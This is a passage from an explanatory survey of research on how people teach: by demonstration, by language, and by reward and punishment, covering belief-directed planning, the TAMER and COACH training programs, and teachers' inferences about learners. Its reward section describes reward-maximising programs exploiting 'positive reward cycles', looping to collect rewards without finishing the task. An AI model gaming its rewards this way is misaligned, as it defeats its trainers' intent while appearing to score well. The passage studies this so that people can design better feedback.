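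### Weighing the task against the observer's beliefs

The 2016 model scores a path only by what an observer would conclude from it. It cannot explain how a demonstrator decides whether a clearer path is worth a loss of points. The follow-up study therefore introduced a second model, which Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, developed further under the name *belief-directed planning*. Each step is worth:

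task reward + β × (the observer's belief in the truth after the step − that belief before it)

The demonstrator plans ahead to get the highest total, giving somewhat less weight to later steps. β is the number of points the demonstrator would give up to take the observer from certainly wrong to certainly right, and is different from the β in the softmax rule. When β is 0, the demonstrator just does the task.

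In the grass example, the robot's belief that grass is allowed rises by 1/2 if the teacher walks on the grass and falls by 1/6 if the teacher takes the pavement, a difference of 2/3. Suppose the teacher would rather stay off the grass because they have just cleaned their shoes, but the robot doesn't know this. With a β of 3, the teacher will still choose the grass if the penalty for dirty shoes is less than 2 points.

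Ho and colleagues found that this model explained the showing group's paths across the coloured tiles significantly better than ordinary planning for seven of the eight reward functions, compared with one of the eight for people who were only doing the task. In the 2020 analysis, the average β was 5.31 in the showing group. An observer with no information gives the true reward function a probability of 1/8, so convincing that observer completely was worth about 7/8 × 5.31, or 4.6 points, to the average demonstrator. The average β was 2.55 in the other group, even though they had no observer to convince. Adding belief change did not significantly improve the fit for that group, so its estimate may mean little, but it is still a reason not to treat β as a direct measure of how much somebody wants to teach.

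Extra steps on the coloured grid carried no penalty, so that experiment was a poor test of what people will sacrifice to inform an observer. *Communication in Action* reports another experiment, in which informing the observer could lose people points. Eighty people crossed grids to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point for every step and 10 for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them over the next tile. The jumpers were strong on some rounds, working three times in four, and weak on others, working one time in four. The people crossing the grid always knew which kind they had. Those in the showing group also had to convey this to a partner, and won or lost 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

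An observer could learn about the jumpers simply by counting how often they work. A demonstrator teaching this observer should jump a lot but has no reason to risk landing on red. An observer who also thinks about intentions can learn from the decision to attempt a jump. Suppose that someone who only wants to reach the goal would try a certain jump over a red tile 80 per cent of the time with strong jumpers and 10 per cent of the time with weak ones. The demonstrator tries the jump and fails. An observer who started with even odds and considered only the failure would give "strong" a probability of 1/4. Including the attempt gives "strong" a weight of 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 and "weak" a weight of 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075. The probability of "strong" is then 0.2/0.275, or about 0.73, so seeing someone try the jump and fail can make an observer more confident that the jumpers are strong.

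The showing group jumped more often, and the odds that a given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high as in the other group. Only the version of the model whose observer considers intentions predicted the extra risk. When 320 new people watched the recordings, their odds of judging the jumpers correctly were more than twice as high for paths from the showing group. Telling them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate made no difference.

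Children can be sensitive to whether an adult is demonstrating something to them. *Communication in Action* re-examines an experiment by Butler and Markman (2012), in which an adult tidying up put a block on some paper clips, which stuck to it. Four-year-olds then played with similar blocks that were not magnetic. They tried longer and harder to pick up paper clips if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed the block there without comment or seemed to drop it by accident. The paper's model explains this by the lack of any other reason for the action. Putting the block on the paper clips didn't help with the tidying, but it makes sense if the adult wanted the child to see what would happen.

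### Other explanations for the extra movement

Belief-directed planning fit the showing group's moves better than ordinary planning with more randomness did, which counts against erratic movement as a full explanation of how people move when they have to show something. In the jumper experiment, though, the best-fitting models still treat about 18 per cent of the showing group's moves as random, compared with 3 per cent for the other group. Some of the showing group's apparently random moves may have had a purpose that the model doesn't include.

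A teaching heuristic, a simple rule that uses no model of the learner, is harder to rule out. The rule "touch every safe colour and go over it again" would produce much of what people did on the coloured tiles. Ho and colleagues compared belief-directed planning with ordinary planning, but not with a rule like this one. The risky jumps are better evidence that people were thinking about an observer, since the rule "use the jumpers a lot" would not make people choose the dangerous ones, although "show what the jumpers are for" might.

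Looping could also tell the observer that a demonstration is under way, because retracing one's steps is so inefficient that the observer may wonder why anyone would do it. *Communication in Action* includes a simulated observer that starts out unsure whether the demonstrator means to communicate, and this observer rated the showing group's paths as more likely to be deliberate demonstrations. The demonstrators in the main model cannot have this aim, because they plan for an observer who takes every step as an ordinary attempt to earn points.

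Not everyone who was asked to show did so in the way the model describes. When Milli and Dragan refitted the data from the coloured tiles person by person for a study of robot learners, a model of someone simply doing the task fitted 30 per cent of the showing group better than the model of showing did. The demonstrators never found out how their partners had done, so the experiments measured what people expected to help and gave them no chance to correct those expectations.

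### Showing and telling

A demonstrator who loops over orange tiles could convey the same thing faster by saying "orange is safe". *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstration with language in a game for pairs. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around a screen and collect objects, each worth plus or minus one point. There were eight kinds of object, which differed in colour, shape and whether they were solid or hollow. Only the teacher could see what they were worth. After each attempt, the teacher either sent chat messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to say what each kind of object was worth.

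In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, language and demonstration worked about equally well when a single feature decided the value, such as blue being good and pink bad. Language worked better for rules that combined features, such as "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The researchers' regression implies that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language for the simplest rules and about 3.5 times as high for the most complex. People who learned from demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker. A learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may conclude that triangles are good and miss the rest of the rule.

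*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found a similar pattern among programs that had to develop their own ways of communicating. Demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones, so the pattern does not depend entirely on human habits.

Language has a weakness too, because the teacher has to know how the learner sees the problem. In a second experiment with 284 pairs, Sumers and colleagues hid the colours, shapes and fillings from some teachers, who could see only where the good and bad objects were. These teachers could not name a rule and had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which doesn't help the learner on the next level. Their learners did much worse. Hiding the features made little difference when teachers demonstrated instead.

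Demonstration may have held up so well because most of these teachers were not tailoring it to the learner. Three-quarters of their demonstrations (1,078 of 1,430) earned the highest score possible on that level, and this share did not differ significantly between conditions. Typically, the teacher collected all the good objects in the best corner and then headed for the next best, which is closer to doing the task than to showing someone how it works. A detour to make a point could have left them with fewer objects, whereas on the coloured tiles it carried no penalty. A teacher can produce a score-maximising path without a model of the learner, though they may still choose it deliberately from several equally good ones.

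Teachers who can name the right features may still leave some out. In *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier experiment with a similar game, many teachers who used chat immediately named the most valuable objects, "pink circles", but mentioned only later or not at all that triangles were worthless. Teachers using chat had to guess what their partner still didn't know, while a demonstrator could play well and leave the learner to work out why.

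In the 2023 study, when the rule combined two features, learners who had watched demonstrations rated the game as harder than their teachers did. When teachers used language instead, they and their learners agreed about how hard it was. Teachers who judged a demonstration by how easy it was to give would therefore have underestimated how hard it was to follow.

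## Teaching by reward and punishment

Instead of demonstrating a task, a teacher can let the learner try it and then reward or punish what it does. Suppose that two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him some candy. Alex might decide that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be the right thing to do, since his parents rewarded it. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked which of these reactions people expect when they teach.

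Whether a learner values rewards for themselves or as information matters most once the rewards stop. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences, which he doesn't care for at first. After he graduates, the mentor no longer reads his work. If Allen only wanted the praise, he should now go back to his old style, just as an animal stops visiting a place where it no longer finds honey. But he has a reason to keep writing short, clear sentences if he took the praise as information about good writing.

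### Collecting rewards or interpreting them

A *reward-maximising learner* treats the teacher's rewards as a quantity to collect. It values an action a in a state s at:

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

f₀ is the teacher's feedback on that action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback the learner expects on later steps if it always makes the most profitable choice. γ is the *discount rate*, which was 0.75 for Sophie's program in the kitchen game. Like that program, the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

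An *action-signalling learner* treats the teacher's feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher wants. It applies Bayes' rule to every policy π that the teacher might have in mind:

P(π | feedback so far) ∝ P(π) × P(f | s, a, π) × P(f′ | s′, a′, π) × …

P(π) is the prior, and each further term is the probability of one piece of feedback if π is the policy the teacher wants. In each state, the learner takes the action most likely to be correct. The probability that an action is correct is the sum of the probabilities of all the policies that select it.

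Ho and colleagues built a learner like this for feedback between −1 and 1. The likelihood of feedback f is 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it was not. Praise counts as 0.5, which gives likelihoods of 0.73 and 0.27. If two actions seem equally likely to be the correct one and the teacher praises one of them, the learner gives that action a 0.73 probability of being correct. A biscuit counts as 1 and would make the probability 0.88 instead. If the teacher does nothing, f is 0, both likelihoods are 1/2 and the learner's beliefs stay the same.

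### Positive reward cycles

Both learners respond the same way to a reward for a single lever press, but they can behave very differently when a task has several steps and the learner can go back and earn the same reward again.

Suppose a dog is three steps from a house, and the task ends when it goes in. Its owner gives +1 for each step towards the house and 0 for each step back. With a discount rate of 0.9, going straight home earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, so a reward-maximising dog never goes in. An action-signalling dog given the same rewards learns that every step towards the house is correct, so it goes home.

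The loop that tempts the reward-maximising dog is a *positive reward cycle*, which brings the learner back to where it started and earns more than the behaviour the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues prove that if a teacher's feedback contains such a cycle and never changes, it cannot teach the intended policy to a learner that maximises reward. Such a learner ends up with whichever policy earns the most, and the cycle by definition earns more than the intended policy.

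The owner can remove the cycle by punishing steps back. With a penalty of 2 for each one, a step forward and back earns 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the dog goes home. Any penalty above 0.71 is enough, because a dog one step from the door earns 1 by going in, but 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 minus the penalty by stepping back first and then taking two steps home. The owner could also reward the dog only for entering the house, so that it earns nothing along the way.

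A teacher who expects the learner to maximise reward should therefore avoid these cycles, or remove them when the learner starts to exploit them, while a teacher who expects the learner to treat rewards as signals about which actions are right has no reason to do so.

### Teaching virtual dogs and children

Ho and colleagues tested this with cartoon dogs on a board of nine tiles. A path ran up the left side from the starting corner and then along the top to a house in the upper right corner. The other four tiles were garden. The teacher had to train the dog to follow the path to the house. After each step, the teacher used a slider to give the dog anything from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise marked in between.

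In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move. When the researchers combined each person's responses, they found that 36 of the 39 had created at least one positive reward cycle. They counted a loop through the garden only if that person had also said that a dog would prefer that mixture of rewards and punishments to nothing. The longest loop went up the path, one step towards the house and back through the garden to the start. A dog walking it would have received an average net reward of 1.20, slightly more than the value of a helping of treats.

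Shocks and treats might seem like incentives, while scolding and praise seem more like messages, so the researchers had another 80 people do the same task. Half could give only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and half only verbal feedback. The type of feedback made almost no difference, as the researchers found cycles in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group.

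People rewarded different things. Fifteen of the original 39 mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as one would for an action-signalling learner. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. Most of these 16 had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they probably understood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog would think in terms of path and garden. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) found only one person whose feedback suited a reward-maximising learner.

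A teacher might reward every step at first and plan to withdraw the rewards later. In the next experiment, 37 people trained a single dog for eight "days". They believed the dog was responding to them, but the researchers had programmed it to improve regardless of their feedback. It performed perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the long loop on day eight. Rewards for correct steps had shrunk by then, but the loop still earned the dog 0.67 on average.

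When another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days, the loop earned only 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. So people cut back their rewards as the dog improves. But they still rewarded correct steps on the path, and the experiment did not test shorter loops, such as stepping back and forth.

The teachers in these experiments never saw a dog exploit their rewards. In the last set of experiments, people trained programs that learned from their feedback. The three versions had 180 people each, and each person trained one of six programs for ten days of up to ten steps. Two programs were action-signalling learners with different priors. The other four were reward-maximising learners. Two were *model-free* and learned the value of each move by trial and error. The other two were *model-based* and had an accurate model of how the board worked, which they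 used to plan ahead. One model-free and one model-based program started with high reward estimates for moves they had not tried.

The dogs made a random move one time in five in one version and always did what they had learned in another. The third version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without tracking mud onto the carpet. In all three, teachers got every kind of learner to stay mostly on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the action-signalling learners to finish the task. Reward-maximising learners tended to wander along the path collecting rewards without going in. The model-based ones were harder to teach than the model-free ones because planning made them better at finding the loop that earned the most reward.

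The reward-maximising programs could still be taught. Ho and colleagues also simulated teachers who punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path and gave a reward only for reaching the house. All six programs learned the task from these teachers.

The human teachers did not switch to feedback like this when a learner exploited their rewards. They did not reduce their rewards for correct steps along the path any more for reward-maximising learners than for action-signalling ones. In the version with random moves, they even gave somewhat higher rewards to the model-based learners than to the model-free ones. This analysis did not cover punishments, so some teachers may have punished backward steps more, but usually not enough to break the cycle. The teachers also had at most 100 steps to notice the problem and work out a solution.

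### Did the teachers really expect an action-signalling learner?

A teacher might think that a dog wants rewards but doesn't plan ahead to get them. Such a dog would take the action with the best immediate reward, so rewarding each correct step would be enough to teach it. In the earlier example, even without penalties, a reward-maximising dog goes straight home if its discount rate is below about 0.62.

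Ho and colleagues reply that the cycles in people's feedback would tempt learners with a wide range of discount rates. They also note that 35 of the 39 people in the first experiment said a dog would accept being scolded twice to be praised four times. But someone can believe that a dog would like this trade without believing that it would plan six steps ahead to get it. A dog that does plan would still exploit the cycle if it knew the day would soon end. If the dog in the example has five steps left, it can step forward, step back and then go home, earning 3.20 instead of 2.71.

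Learners may also have preferences of their own. The dog in the example would go straight home if every step tired it enough to cancel out about 0.42 of a reward. The models leave out such preferences, and the researchers gave people no reason to think the dogs had any.

The live experiments are better evidence against these explanations, because a teacher who thought the learner was short-sighted or lazy could see it turning back for more rewards. But they do not show that the teachers were thinking about how the learner would interpret a reward. The teachers may have followed the rule "reward what is right and punish what is wrong" out of habit, which would also explain why they did not adapt. The 16 people who rewarded any step onto the path are a problem for both accounts, because an action-signalling learner rewarded for walking away from the house would conclude that walking away was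 correct.

Ho and colleagues also point out that rewards can be incentives and messages at once. If they were only messages, a teacher could just as well use shocks to mean "correct" and biscuits to mean "wrong", but hardly anyone would find that natural.

In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expected a harmless punishment that communicated something to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations preferred it. People also looked for the message in a punishment, and expected it to teach more when the message was easy to work out. These findings are hard to explain if people think of punishment only as something unpleasant that the learner will try to avoid. However, the experiments measured people's expectations, which may not match how well each kind of punishment works.

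What people learn from a punishment also depends on what they already believe about the person giving it. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes experiments by Radkani and Saxe in which people read about an authority punishing someone in an imaginary society. Their prior opinions of the act and the authority affected how much the punishment changed those opinions. A teacher who punishes a learner to show that something is wrong may instead convince the learner that the teacher is unfair.

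### TAMER and feedback as a judgement

*Social is special* calls the results of letting people train reward-maximising programs "spectacularly disappointing". The programs often unlearned what people had taught them or picked up behaviour nobody intended. From 2009, several groups designed programs around other ideas of what a person's feedback means.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone reasoned that a person watching a program already considers an action's long-term effects when judging it, so the program does not need to add up future rewards. TAMER learns to predict the feedback the trainer would give each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. In the dog example, it would predict 1 for a step towards the house and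 0 for a step back, so it would go straight in.

The prediction is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe the state and the action. When the trainer gives feedback h, TAMER updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (h − predicted feedback) × features

If TAMER predicted 0.2 and the trainer gives 1, the error is 0.8, and the update moves the prediction towards 1. If the trainer gives no feedback, the weights stay the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may already be satisfied.

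People also take time to react, and a fast program may have taken another action before they press a key. Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Mountain Car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and TAMER spread each piece of feedback evenly over the period from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. If a key press came just as an action ended, that action got none of the feedback, the one before it got 25 per cent and each of the two before that got 37.5 per cent.

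Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and after two practice runs, their programs cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. In earlier work, a program learning without a trainer cleared five lines by its third game and reached its best, 50 lines, after 120 games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games. On Mountain Car, programs trained by 19 people did better over the first few attempts than programs learning alone.

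These results show that people without technical training can teach a program quickly by pressing two keys. Because the comparison programs received no human feedback, the results do not show that TAMER interprets feedback better than a reward-maximising learner would.

### Silence as feedback

TAMER learns nothing from silence, but some trainers use silence to mean something. A trainer who rewards correct actions and rarely punishes mistakes is giving useful information by doing nothing. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) introduced two programs that take this into account. They work like an action-signalling learner, but the likelihood of a reward, a punishment or silence also depends on the trainer's strategy:

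P(π | feedback so far) ∝ P(π) × the product of P(feedback | whether the action is correct under π, the trainer's strategy)

Suppose that a trainer rewards 80 per cent of correct actions, punishes 10 per cent of incorrect ones and otherwise stays silent. The trainer is then silent after 20 per cent of correct actions and 90 per cent of incorrect ones. If a learner knows this strategy and starts from even odds, silence lowers its probability that the action was correct from 0.5 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 0.18. If the trainer instead punishes 80 per cent of incorrect actions and rewards only 10 per cent of correct ones, silence raises the probability to about 0.82.

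One of the two programs must be given the trainer's strategy in advance, while the other infers it during training. In user studies, people used various strategies, including some in which silence was informative, and the programs learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number to maximise. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, likewise found that people give feedback in many different ways, so no fixed interpretation will suit every trainer.

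### COACH and feedback that depends on progress

All these programs assume that a trainer will judge the same action in the same way however well the learner is doing. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers might instead raise their standards as the learner improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption by asking people to train another virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing some green tiles.

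The dog made three trips. On the first two, it cut straight across the green tiles, took a safe but indirect route or took the best route, depending on the group. On the third, it always took the safe, indirect route. People rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third trip got an average of 9.8 from people whose dog had previously crossed the green tiles, −18.3 from those whose dog had taken the indirect route and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best one. The same step could therefore get praise or punishment, depending on what the dog had done before.

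MacGlashan and colleagues argue that feedback like this resembles the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is again the total future reward after an action, but now for a learner that then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the learner might take in that state, weighted by how often it takes each one. So the advantage measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does.

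Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5, and deserves praise, if the learner nearly always takes the worst action, but its advantage is about −5 if the learner nearly always takes the best. Praise for the best action also fades as the learner adopts it. If the learner chooses evenly between the middle and best actions, V is 7.5 and the best action has an advantage of 2.5. Once it takes the best action nine times in ten, V is 9.5 and the advantage is 0.5. People likewise gradually reduced their rewards to the dog as it improved.

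The advantage function does not fully match the ratings, though. A dog that repeats its usual route is doing no better or worse than usual, so its steps should get about 0, but people gave −18.3. They may have compared the dog with what they wanted from it, or expected their earlier feedback to have had some effect.

COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", uses feedback f to adjust the numbers θ that determine its policy:

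change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing θ would increase it most, and α is the step size. Dividing by π(s, a) prevents common actions from changing more just because they receive feedback more often. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. For instance, if a program with a softmax policy is choosing evenly between two actions, adjusts one preference number and has a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises the probability of the rewarded action from 0.5 to 0.62.

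Praise can make TAMER less likely to repeat an action. If it predicts a reward of 5 for an action and the trainer gives 1, the error is −4, so TAMER predicts a lower reward for that action next time and may choose another. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose with a wheeled robot. Using many quick rewards, they taught it to stay still when it saw a pink ball and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still. They gave it one small reward for this, and it drove forward. With COACH, any reward for staying would have made the robot more likely to stay.

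The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simple ones but failed at the other two, which required combining earlier lessons. In one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. COACH can spread a reward over a long series of past actions, while TAMER assigns it only to very recent ones. But the only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who used techniques that COACH was built to support, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other people would do.

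Later versions of both programs used neural networks. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) adapted TAMER to tasks with far more complex states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did the same for COACH and tested it in Minecraft with only the screen image as input. Language models usually learn from a different kind of human feedback, in which people choose the better of two answers.

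Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed COACH with trainers who based their feedback on the policy they want, on a reward function or on the advantage function. They found that COACH could end up with a worse policy than necessary in all three cases, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proved that a modified version, E-COACH, converges with all three kinds of feedback.

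## How teachers predict what a learner knows and will conclude

Someone who chooses an example, a path or a reward is predicting what the learner will infer from it. In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred those predictions from how people taught, so a teacher who followed a simple rule could look like one who was thinking about the learner. A more direct method is to show people a learner and some evidence, and ask what the learner will conclude.

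### Predicting when someone will change their mind

Magid, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Changing minds*, did this with 206 children, most of them five or six years old. Each child met a frog puppet that liked rubber ducks and saw two boxes, a duck box with 45 ducks and 15 ping-pong balls and a ball box with 45 balls and 15 ducks. While the frog was under the table, the experimenter covered the fronts of the boxes and either swapped them or left them in place. The frog came back and watched her take several ducks in a row out of the duck box. With some children, she looked away and grabbed the ducks quickly, as if at random. With others, she peered in and felt around for each one. The children had to say where the frog now thought the duck box was.

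The frog knew that the boxes sometimes moved. Suppose it first thinks there is one chance in ten that the boxes have swapped. A random grab produces a duck about three times in four from the duck box and one time in four from the other, so three ducks in a row are about 27 times as likely to come from the duck box. If the ducks come from the box the frog took for the ball box, the odds of a swap rise from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 0.75. Five ducks raise it to 0.96. But anyone looking for ducks can find three in either box, so if the experimenter picks them deliberately, the probability should stay at 0.1.

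The children's answers largely followed this pattern:

| What happened | Children who said the frog would think the duck box was in the new place |
|---|---|
| Boxes swapped, five ducks taken at random | 77% |
| Boxes swapped, three ducks taken at random | 63% |
| Boxes swapped, three ducks picked out | 13% |
| Boxes left in place, three ducks taken at random | 3% |
| Boxes left in place, three ducks picked out | 27% |

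The children always knew where the duck box was. When the boxes had swapped, they would always have chosen the new place if they had simply assumed that the frog knew too, and never if they had expected the frog to stick to its old belief. Only 13 per cent chose the new place when the experimenter picked the ducks out.

The percentages leave out 56 children who had lost track of the boxes or of the frog's original belief, though the overall pattern remained when the researchers included them. The evidence that children expected five ducks to be more convincing than three is weak, since the difference could easily be due to chance. The experimenter pretended to take a phone call asking her for ducks, so that nobody would think she was teaching the frog. The children were therefore predicting how a literal learner would respond to evidence, and the formal models of teaching start from the same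 prediction.

### What adults expect of children learning words

Adults may have more trouble predicting learning over a longer period. *Does the public know what researchers know?* (2023) asked 347 adults 11 questions about Gabriel, an imaginary preschooler learning new words. Each question was about a well-established finding from research on children. The adults included students, parents, people without children and speech-language pathologists, who treat language problems.

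Most people were right about eight of the findings. For example, 93 per cent knew that if Gabriel sees a familiar object and an unfamiliar one and hears the word "wug", he will think it means the unfamiliar one. Nearly everyone knew that pointing at an object helps a child learn its name.

They did much worse on the other three, which concern memory and learning from repeated experience. Only half knew that children learn words better when the repetitions are spread out, which is no better than guessing between two options. 36 per cent thought varied settings would help more than a single repeated one, and 26 per cent thought Gabriel could learn words from scenes that are each ambiguous, by noticing which object is there whenever he hears a particular word.

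Experience with children made little difference. Parents did better than students on the question about ambiguous scenes, but only 36 per cent of parents got it right. Speech-language pathologists who worked with young children were less likely than their colleagues to recognise the benefits of spreading out repetitions.

So these adults could predict which meaning a child would find most likely, but had a poor idea of how a child's memory responds to different kinds of practice. They may have taken difficulty as a sign that practice wouldn't work. When another 91 students rated how hard each task would be for Gabriel, the three memory tasks got the highest average ratings, and students who answered a memory question wrong tended to rate that task as harder than those who answered it correctly. Spreading out repetitions does make learning feel harder, but the effort of recalling a half-forgotten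 word is part of why it works. However, the students rated difficulty after answering, and someone who had just said that Gabriel couldn't learn a word in a certain way would naturally call that task difficult. The ratings therefore don't show that perceived difficulty caused the mistakes.

### Inferring what a learner is missing

The children in the frog experiment had watched the frog form its belief, but teachers often have to work out what a learner believes from what it does. Sevan Harootonian and colleagues designed a game to study this in *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*. The teacher sees a map of circles joined by links, with a number of points in each circle. A learner starts at the top, moves down row by row and collects the points along the way. It knows only some of the links and takes the best route it can find using those. The teacher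 knows all the links and sees the learner's route, but not which links the learner knows. The teacher then reveals one link to help the learner find a better route.

Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, give an example from the game's instructions. The start is worth nothing and leads to A, B and C. Every other circle above the bottom row leads to the circles directly and diagonally below it. The points are:

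| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row below the start | A: 2 | B: 1 | C: 0 |
| Second row | D: 0 | E: 1 | F: 0 |
| Bottom row | G: 3 | H: 1 | I: 0 |

The learner goes through A, E and H and earns 4 points. It could have earned 6 by going from E to G, so it must not know that link. A teacher can therefore gain the learner 2 points by revealing that link, but would gain it nothing by revealing the link from E to I.

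This kind of reasoning from a choice back to what the chooser must have known is called *inverse planning*. The *Bayes-optimal teacher* does it for every set of links that the learner might know and gives each link x the value:

U(x) = the sum, over every possible set K, of P(K | route) × (V(K with x added) − V(K))

K is a set of links the learner might know, and V(K) is the most points a learner with that knowledge can earn. We calculate P(K | route) with Bayes' rule, where the likelihood is the probability that a learner who knows K would take the observed route. The bracket is the number of points that learner would gain from being shown x, and U(x) is the average gain, weighted by how probable each K is given the route.

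Suppose the teacher starts by treating all sets of links as equally likely. U is 2 for the link from E to G, because the learner gains 2 points whatever else it knows. U is only about 0.33 for the link from D to G. Going through A, D and G would earn 5 points, so the learner must be missing the link from A to D, the link from D to G, or both. Revealing the link from D to G gains the learner a point only if it already knows the link from A to D, which has a probability of about 1/3.

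A much easier method is the *reward heuristic*, which scores a link by adding the points at its two ends. The link from E to G scores 1 + 3 = 4, the highest on the map, so a teacher using this heuristic chooses the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher.

But suppose the learner had gone through B, E and G instead, earning 5 points. A teacher using the reward heuristic would again reveal the link from E to G, even though the learner has just used it. The Bayes-optimal teacher would notice that going through A, E and G earns 6 points, and infer that the learner doesn't know at least one of the links from the start to A and from A to E. Revealing either link has about a one in three chance of gaining the learner a point.

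### Mentalizers and rule-followers

In the first experiment, some people's choices fitted the Bayes-optimal teacher, while others' fitted simpler heuristics. Their scores formed two clusters, with the teachers who reasoned about the learner's mind in the higher one. An average of everyone's choices would have described neither group well. In an earlier account of the task, *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) described teachers as using a blend of the two approaches, and also found that the most effective teachers reasoned about the learner.

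People also changed their approach to suit the graphs they were given. In one experiment, some people practised on graphs where the reward heuristic picked the same link as the Bayes-optimal teacher, and others practised on graphs where it picked a much worse one. Everyone then taught with the same test graphs, where the heuristic always failed. Those who had practised where it worked relied on it more and taught worse. The teachers never found out how their learners had done, so feedback cannot explain the difference. Those who had practised where the heuristic failed may have noticed that the most rewarding link was often useless.

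The researchers also tried an exercise to encourage mentalizing. Before choosing a link to reveal on each practice graph, some people had to mark three links they thought the learner didn't know. They taught better than people who did no exercise, and still did in the test, after the exercise had stopped. Another group had to mark three links next to the most valuable circles. This brought their choices closer to the reward heuristic and could make them teach worse on the test graphs.

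Harootonian and colleagues argue that mentalizing takes effort, so people avoid it when a heuristic seems good enough. The exercise could help by reducing that effort, but it may also have taught people how a learner's route reveals what the learner doesn't know. Some people may have been willing to think about the learner all along without seeing this connection. In the version for language models, whose general instructions closely match the ones for people, the exercise comes with worked examples, one of which explains that a learner who had known about a better link would have used it.

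On many graphs, a heuristic leads to the same choice with less effort, so using one is not necessarily a mistake. *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* (2026), a review of teaching in humans and other animals, argues that theories have often confused what teaching does with how the teacher does it. Some animals teach using simple heuristics, so behaviour that helps a learner is weak evidence that the teacher was thinking about the learner's mind.

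### Keeping up with a learner

The graph task involves a new learner every time, but most teachers see the same learner again and can improve their guess about what the learner knows. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) model teachers who do not know a learner's background knowledge in advance. The model is *hierarchical* because it represents the teacher's beliefs about the learner's beliefs. The teacher considers several kinds of learner, each with a different prior, and revises how probable each kind is as the learner responds.

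The two pupils who made opposite mistakes with fractions illustrate this. Suppose a new pupil is equally likely to be of either kind. The teacher asks for 1/5 × 2/5, and the pupil answers 2/5. If the first kind of pupil gives this answer nine times in ten and the second kind gives it by accident one time in twenty, the probability that the pupil is of the first kind rises from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.95. The teacher should now concentrate on multiplication. A teacher who finds that most of a class makes this mistake could also start with a higher probability that the next pupil is of the first kind.

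In two online experiments with a total of 312 adults, Chen, Palacci and colleagues found that teachers chose examples to suit what learners already knew and changed them in response to feedback. People can therefore tailor their teaching to a particular learner, which the experiments with rectangles and lines could not show.

Ross and Andreas built a program, AToM, that does something similar. It infers what a student believed before the lesson and chooses examples to lead the student to correct beliefs. With simulated students, it taught fractions, English word forms and mathematical functions better than language models and standard Bayesian teaching did. With human students, both AToM and the language models did better than the easier baseline of randomly chosen examples.

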